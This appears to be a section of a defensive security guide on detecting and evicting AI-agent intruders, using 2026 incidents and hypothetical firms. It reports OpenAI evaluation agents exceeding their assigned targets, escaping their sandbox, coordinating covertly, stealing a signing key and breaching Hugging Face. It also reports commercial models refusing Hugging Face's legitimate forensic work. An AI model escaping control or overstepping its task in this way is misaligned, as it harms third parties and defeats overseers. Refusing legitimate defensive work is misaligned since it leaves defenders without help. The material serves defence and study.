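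Elastic warns that rules requiring a particular sequence of events are easier to evade than rules that detect a single serious result. So Tarnside shouldn't hold every alert until a second one arrives. If an ordinary ward account suddenly gains administrator rights, that alone should prompt a phone call.

### Decoy systems and decoy credentials

A decoy avoids the base-rate problem because it has no legitimate use. A honeypot is a system set up to attract intruders, and a decoy credential is a password or key that gives no access and alerts the defender when somebody tries it. Calder could leave a decoy credential in a configuration file on the accounts server. No employee needs it, so almost any use of it deserves attention.

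Decoys cause some false alarms, for example when a technician scans the network for weak passwords. Suppose Calder has one false alarm a month and one intrusion a year, with a 50% chance that the intrusion sets off a decoy. Only about one alert in 25 would be real, but Calder would get just 12 or 13 alerts a year and could investigate all of them in less than a working day.

Agents may be especially prone to touching decoys, because many of them test whatever they find. The agents in the July campaign, for example, checked whether credentials worked before sharing them with one another. If the intruder finds 20 real credentials and 5 decoys on Calder's servers and can't tell them apart, trying four at random gives about a 62% chance of hitting at least one decoy, while trying all 25 makes it certain.

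SANS argues that the reconnaissance at Hugging Face appeared as weak signals, none strong enough for anyone to have escalated it, and that agents cannot easily distinguish real credentials and systems from fake ones. It recommends liberal use of decoys, including fake identities and whole fake clusters, to slow the attacker down and give defenders alerts they can trust. OpenAI is adding what it calls deception-based tripwires to its research environment. Neither organisation has published figures on how often decoys catch an agent, and agents could become harder to fool as models improve. Decoys would still slow down an agent that suspected some credentials were fake, because it would hesitate to use the real ones too.

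Each decoy detects a particular stage of an intrusion. A fake password reveals lateral movement, while a fake customer in the contracts database reveals collection, because nobody should open that customer's file. A control channel that runs over permitted web traffic may never touch a decoy. Calder has to make sure that the fake password gives no access and that its own backup software doesn't open the fake customer's file every night.

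Researchers can use a honeypot on the open internet to study how agents behave, but Calder would learn very little about its own network from the alerts, because strangers attack such a honeypot constantly. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that organisations which already run honeypots start recording agent activity, since policymakers have almost no data on how common autonomous attacks are.

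### The alerts at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had more detection tools than most companies. Its software used language models to separate real signals from daily noise, and the company says that correlating those signals revealed the compromise. But on Thursday 16 July, it announced that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that week began on Monday, nobody recognised the intrusion until at least 43 hours after a worker first disclosed its secrets early on Saturday.

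The second-hand accounts of the delay differ. noze, summarising the company's later timeline, writes that several layers of security software produced signals, but that the severity of the alerts was not raised as it should have been and nothing connected the signals during the attack. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the software did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call staff.

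The second version fits the company's statement better, since correlation eventually exposed the attack. The software may also have made some connections on Saturday and the decisive ones on Monday. The difference affects whether a defender should repair the rules for combining alerts or the rules for when to wake somebody. In both accounts, signals existed but no urgent warning reached a person in time.

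Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This is the right fix for an attack that began on a Saturday, but it depends on rating each signal's severity correctly. Judging by the base-rate arithmetic, a responder paged for every signal would probably soon have stopped answering.

### The alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents two weeks before they got into Hugging Face. On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep (a check of many machines for services that will answer) in the research environment. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff then advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

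The agents had gained administrator rights over that service the evening before the alert. Two days after the alert, they were running their own programs there. The evaluation continued until heavy agent activity made the service unavailable late on 4 July.

A second alert came on 5 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken over the service, and they shut it down the same day. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, after repairs. But the leaders of incident detection and response had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered, and agents soon got out again.

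Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed these warnings or failed to act on them. The 27 June alert was one it failed to act on. The detector was right, and the responders correctly identified what had caused the alert, but they seem to have treated a known cause as a harmless one. When agents are supposed to attack things as part of an evaluation, the test can explain nearly any alert. It would have been more useful to check whether the agents were attacking only their assigned targets.

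Under OpenAI's new procedure, if monitoring flags something serious and the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also wants evaluations to stop automatically if nobody answers. Under the 30-minute rule, the alert of 27 June should have led to a pause, because the responders had confirmed it. The rule is workable only if false alarms are rare. A team can handle six possible pauses a day, but with a hundred it would probably start declaring alerts false just to avoid pausing.

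After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring of models' reasoning, which it says would have paged its staff more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate already knowing what the agents had done. Calder can't use this kind of monitoring against an intruder because it can't read the reasoning of the intruder's model.

No alert at OpenAI led to a response while its agents were inside Hugging Face. On 17 July, after reading about the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with the internal service. Responders at first had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face.

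On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI machine and the same outside storage account during its investigation. Less than a day after they began comparing evidence, the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack.

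## Removing the intruder and cutting off its AI model

Once someone at Calder Freight reads an alert and believes it, the company has to remove the intruder and keep it out. If an AI agent is carrying out the attack, the company that runs its model may also be able to stop it by closing the account the agent uses.

### The order of response

Calder first cuts the clerk's laptop off from the network but leaves it switched on, so the agent loses its control channel while the contents of the laptop's memory survive. The memory may hold the intruder's programs and keys, which restarting the laptop straight away would destroy.

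Calder should preserve evidence next, because the later steps depend on knowing what the intruder did. It should copy memory, disks and logs to a place the intruder has never been able to reach. Some of the best evidence may be on other people's machines. Schneier quotes Hugging Face as explaining that it retrieved agents' logs from the outside sandbox while stopping the intrusion. Calder would usually need help from the machine's owner or the cloud provider to get such logs, and it should ask on the first day, before anyone deletes the machine.

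The responders then look for every foothold, including accounts the intruder created, devices it registered and programs that restart themselves. At Hugging Face, the agents enrolled their outside sandbox in the corporate VPN, which could have given them a way back even after the company had cleaned every worker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to register its own devices in victims' cloud accounts. Such a device can stay registered after the victim changes their password.

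Calder should replace most credentials only after it has dealt with the footholds, or the intruder may collect the new ones. Anthropic describes criminals whose malware kept collecting new login sessions from victims' computers after the victims had reset their accounts. But Calder should immediately cancel any credential the intruder is currently using to steal data, even if it has to replace that credential again later.

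Calder should replace every secret a compromised machine could read, even if the logs contain no record of the intruder reading it. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because much of the agents' traffic was unreadable until analysts decrypted it. Replacing only those secrets would have left the other three quarters working. Hugging Face replaced the secrets it knew about and began a broader replacement as a precaution. Calder should replace signing keys first, because an intruder with a valid key can forge a new token for each one Calder cancels.

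Rebuilding means reinstalling machines from clean copies instead of trying to delete whatever the intruder left. Backups can be compromised too. Anthropic found that a French-speaking hacktivist had tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect the system. Calder should get its programs from the vendors, restore only data from the backup, and prefer a backup made before the first sign of the intruder. It should then watch the rebuilt machines closely for anyone trying to return.

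Calder should start notifications as soon as it knows whom the intrusion might affect, although most lists put this step last. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement, brought in outside forensic specialists, and advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

Victims can also solve the case by contacting each other. OpenAI and Hugging Face could match their stolen credentials on 20 July only because their responders had done routine work properly. OpenAI had preserved the agents' stored files before removing them, and Hugging Face knew which credentials it had already replaced.

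The companies had an earlier chance to link the intrusion to OpenAI, when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer. OpenAI dates that contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July. If Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI machine's name in its evidence and mentioned it then, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they took over more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. A victim that hears from a worried customer should share a few technical traces for the customer to check.

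### Why partial clean-up fails

*How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, published by Symantec in November, describes a September intrusion that began on a compromised web server. On the first day, the intruders typed commands by hand and made typing errors. Security software blocked every harmful program they tried to run, but they still had access to the server. The next day they returned with long, error-free commands that an AI appears to have written, and within minutes they were collecting credentials and moving to other machines. The blocked programs were a reason to isolate the server on the first day.

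OpenAI's first clean-up, in early July, was much more thorough. It blocked the known flaw in its internal service, revoked the agents' credentials, and brought a rebuilt service online at 01:16 on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw in the same service.

The agents also rebuilt their message board using a new method. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. Reinstalling a server can't remove a habit that a model acquired in training. Calder will not face this problem with a criminal's agent, but a company that trains its own agents might.

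The second failure came from the service's stolen signing key. Nobody at OpenAI knew that agents had taken it on 13 July, so nobody replaced it. The copy they left behind still worked six days later, when agents running on a different model used it. They could use the key whether or not the agents that stole it were still running.

A far larger clean-up began on 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI also reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

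OpenAI then had to shut down the models themselves. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights, but it found another version, with little traffic, still running on 29 July. OpenAI missed this version despite having its own records of what it was running, and a victim searching for an intruder's footholds has much less information.

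Hugging Face closed both flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. Without the fixes, the rebuilt machines would have been open to the next malicious dataset. According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked workloads across the cluster from reaching the service that had given the agents cloud credentials.

Rebuilding a whole group of machines is often safer than cleaning only the ones that look infected. noze reports that the agents had set up programs that restarted themselves on 11 Hugging Face machines. If responders have a 95% chance of finding the foothold on each machine, independently of the others, their chance of finding all 11 is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. The agents ran code on 41 workers, and if they had left a foothold on each, the chance of finding them all would fall to 12%. Rebuilding every worker avoids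 this search, but it does not revoke stolen keys or remove enrolled devices.

Isolating machines quickly conflicts with finding every foothold first. If Calder disconnects one laptop, the intruder may notice and switch to a foothold that Calder hasn't found. Waiting until every foothold is found lets responders remove them all at once, which makes some sense against a patient human spy. Against an agent that can spread in hours, waiting usually does more harm than alerting the intruder. Calder should isolate what it has found, block outbound traffic from the rest of that segment, and then continue searching.

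### A time budget

Suppose an alert goes off at Calder at 20:00 on Saturday and a technician reads it at 09:00 on Monday. That 37-hour delay is nearly three times the 13 hours that the July agents took to get from one worker to control of several clusters, and other intruders in 2026 were faster.

| Intrusion | What the intruder achieved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | From a first command to high-level access in several clusters | Under 13 hours |
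| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group (Anthropic) | From one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| Some ARTEX users (FBI) | From choosing a target to privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| American retailer (Symantec) | From the switch to AI-written commands to lateral movement | Minutes |

These cases show how fast an intrusion can go, not how long one takes on average. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, and the retailer's intruders already had a foothold when the timing began. Calder can still use three hours as a planning limit without assuming that every intruder will be that fast.

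The limit has to cover everything from the intruder's first visible action until Calder cuts the connection. The figures below are invented, except for the hour allowed for a decision, which comes from Florian Roth's estimate for taking a production system offline.

| Step | Calder today | Calder with a night-time monitoring service |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
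| Somebody reads it | 37 hours | 15 minutes |
| Somebody decides to act | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Somebody disconnects the machines | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total | 38.5 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |

Waiting for someone to read the alert takes up 96% of the first total, so software that raised it instantly would hardly help. Once somebody is watching at night, the decision becomes the longest step. Calder can shorten it by agreeing in advance who may disconnect which machines without asking anyone. OpenAI is now writing such rules for its own incidents, covering who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their return to service.

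OpenAI's response on Sunday 19 July shows how much can happen within a few hours of an alert. Its monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account just before 01:00 on Monday.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a serious finding, after allowing up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If responders had paused the runs an hour after the alert on 19 July, they would have cut the agents off before they read the secrets at 14:43. A procedure like this would have been too slow for the retailer, because the intruders needed only minutes and only software can respond that quickly.

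### When software should disconnect a machine

Automatic isolation is worthwhile when, on average, it prevents more loss than the harm done by false alarms. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *B* the loss avoided by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the harm from disconnecting an innocent user. The condition is then *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

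Suppose a wrongly disconnected office computer costs Tarnside Hospitals $50 in lost work, and immediate isolation in a real intrusion saves $50,000. Isolating a computer is then worthwhile if the alert has more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. Even this low threshold may be hard to meet, because Tarnside has intrusions on very few days and false alarms on nearly every day. The table assumes two intrusions a year and independent errors among the three detectors from the previous section.

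| Software disconnects an account and its computer when | Wrong disconnections a year | Their cost | Intrusions cut off a year | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three detectors agree | 2,190 | $109,500 | 1.8 | $89,600 |
| All three agree | 15 | $730 | 1.0 | $51,200 |

The looser rule catches more intruders but costs more than it saves. Tarnside should let software act alone when all three detectors agree, and page a person when only two do.

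Neither rule is good enough for the laboratory system. If a wrong disconnection costs $200,000 in cancelled operations and a correct one still saves $50,000, isolation is worthwhile only if the alert has at least an 80% chance of being real. The hospital can choose a milder automatic action, such as blocking the system's internet access while keeping its connection to the wards. This would interrupt remote control and exfiltration while still letting surgeons receive their results.

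An intruder who learns what triggers automatic isolation could use it to disconnect half the hospital, so Tarnside should cap the number of machines that software may cut off in an hour and exempt the emergency department. The isolation tool also needs its own well-protected administrator account. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

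### What a model provider can detect and stop

An agent that uses a commercial model sends each step of its work to the model's provider. The provider can therefore see things that no victim can, such as the operator's instructions and the attacks on other organisations. In the extortion case that Anthropic reported in August 2025, each of the at least 17 victims would have seen only its own intrusion, while Anthropic could link them all to one customer.

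Providers look for misuse in individual requests and in an account's activity over time. OpenAI's public products include systems that block dangerous security requests before they reach the model. In its programming product, a second model can also review risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records of the July attack, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Anthropic has a team that investigates suspicious operations and closes the accounts behind them. The team also uses its findings to improve Anthropic's safeguards and shares information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

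Bans are fairly common. Anthropic's one-year study covered 832 banned accounts, or about 16 a week. Bans can also stop capable groups. Anthropic's September report describes Chinese-speaking operators who had targeted roughly 50 organisations and used Claude around the clock to search for unknown flaws, until the company banned their accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

But bans often come too late for the first victims. The operators in both of Anthropic's 2025 cases had stolen data before the company stopped them, and so had several of the groups in its September report. One of those groups broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Requests for an attack can resemble legitimate security work, as they did when the operators of GTG-1002 posed as testers. A provider may therefore need to see many such requests before it is confident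 enough to close an account. If it acted on the first suspicious request, it would also ban many defenders.

A ban doesn't evict an intruder either. The agent stops at its next request, but the stolen passwords still work and the programs on victims' machines still run. The operator can continue by hand, open another account or switch to another provider. Calder benefits much more if the provider also warns it, as Anthropic says it warned victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates. Calder can seldom ask for a ban, because it usually can't tell which model an intruder is using. Hugging Face couldn't tell which model its intruder had used when it announced its breach.

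### Hijacked and open-weight models

Companies pay for commercial models through an API key, a secret code that lets a program use the model, with the cost charged to the key's owner. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. All the keys in Anthropic's cases came from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's.

Stolen keys make bans much less effective. When a provider cancels a stolen key, it interrupts the owner's business, while the attacker switches to another key. The hacktivist who tampered with backups ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using a system that switched to each victim's keys as soon as it obtained them. The ShinyHunters affiliates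 used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes an agent built to run without an account that an AI provider could ban. It searches the internet for unprotected AI services and uses them as its model, which also saves money. Symantec's researchers captured its full instructions in summer 2026 with a honeypot that imitated one of these services. The instructions allow up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including scanning for targets, stealing credentials and reinfecting systems that their owners have cleaned.

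The instructions show what the developers wanted, but not how well the agent works. The honeypot did not run the agent's tools, and Poireault reports no confirmed victim. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that total covers everyone who contacted it. Symantec says none of the techniques is new. Relying on strangers' services is also a weakness, because the agent may lose its model whenever an owner notices the bill, although it can look for another.

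When an operator runs an open-weight model on private machines, no provider can see the requests or close the account. The models in Acronis' BOSSAI case made many mistakes, but AISI estimates that open models reach the level of closed ones within months. Bans therefore delay attackers' use of the strongest models more than they prevent it.

Calder can at least avoid supplying the intruder's AI model. Anthropic advises companies to protect AI keys as seriously as any production credential and to buy access only through authorised sellers, since some cheap resellers steal their customers' logins. A spending limit also helps. If Calder normally spends $20 a day on AI, a limit of $60 would stop a thief well short of $168, the median cost of a run against AISI's hardened network. During an intrusion, the company's AI keys are among the credentials to replace, and any unexplained AI bill is worth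 keeping as evidence.

### When models refuse to help defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its records of the attack with leading commercial models. It had to send them large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. The model helped decrypt the attacker's material, list the stolen credentials and reconstruct the order of events. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including working credentials, inside the company.

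It advises other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to test it before an incident. That is easier for a company that hosts AI models than for one with two technicians. Calder could instead hire an incident response firm and ask, before signing, which model the firm uses when a commercial one refuses a request. Calder could then check the answer by having that model tested on harmless material from an old, public incident.

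The other solution is verified access. A provider checks who a security worker is and what the work involves, then relaxes the filters for that person or organisation. OpenAI already vets people who want broader access to GPT-6.2 Astra for security work. The best argument for this approach is that defenders get the strongest models when they need them, while the provider can still monitor their use. Refusing defenders' requests does little to restrain an attacker who has an open-weight model, and can give that attacker an advantage.

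The main objection is that verified accounts are valuable to steal. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. The criminal who attacked 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. All of them failed, but a programme with thousands of members would offer more accounts to attack. Vetting also takes time, so a company that applies on the night of an intrusion may not be approved until the damage is done. Vetting strict enough to keep out people who only pose as defenders could also exclude small companies.

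Hugging Face's experience supports both sides. Commercial safeguards blocked urgent and legitimate work, but an open-weight model did the job well enough, so the lack of verified access delayed the company but caused little other harm that it has described. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Verified access seems worth having if the provider ties it to an organisation, requires a hardware key at login and watches for unusual use. But a defender that relies on it still has to send the intruder's files, and perhaps its own passwords, to another company. A tested local model avoids that, and it keeps working if the intruder has stolen the defender's AI account.
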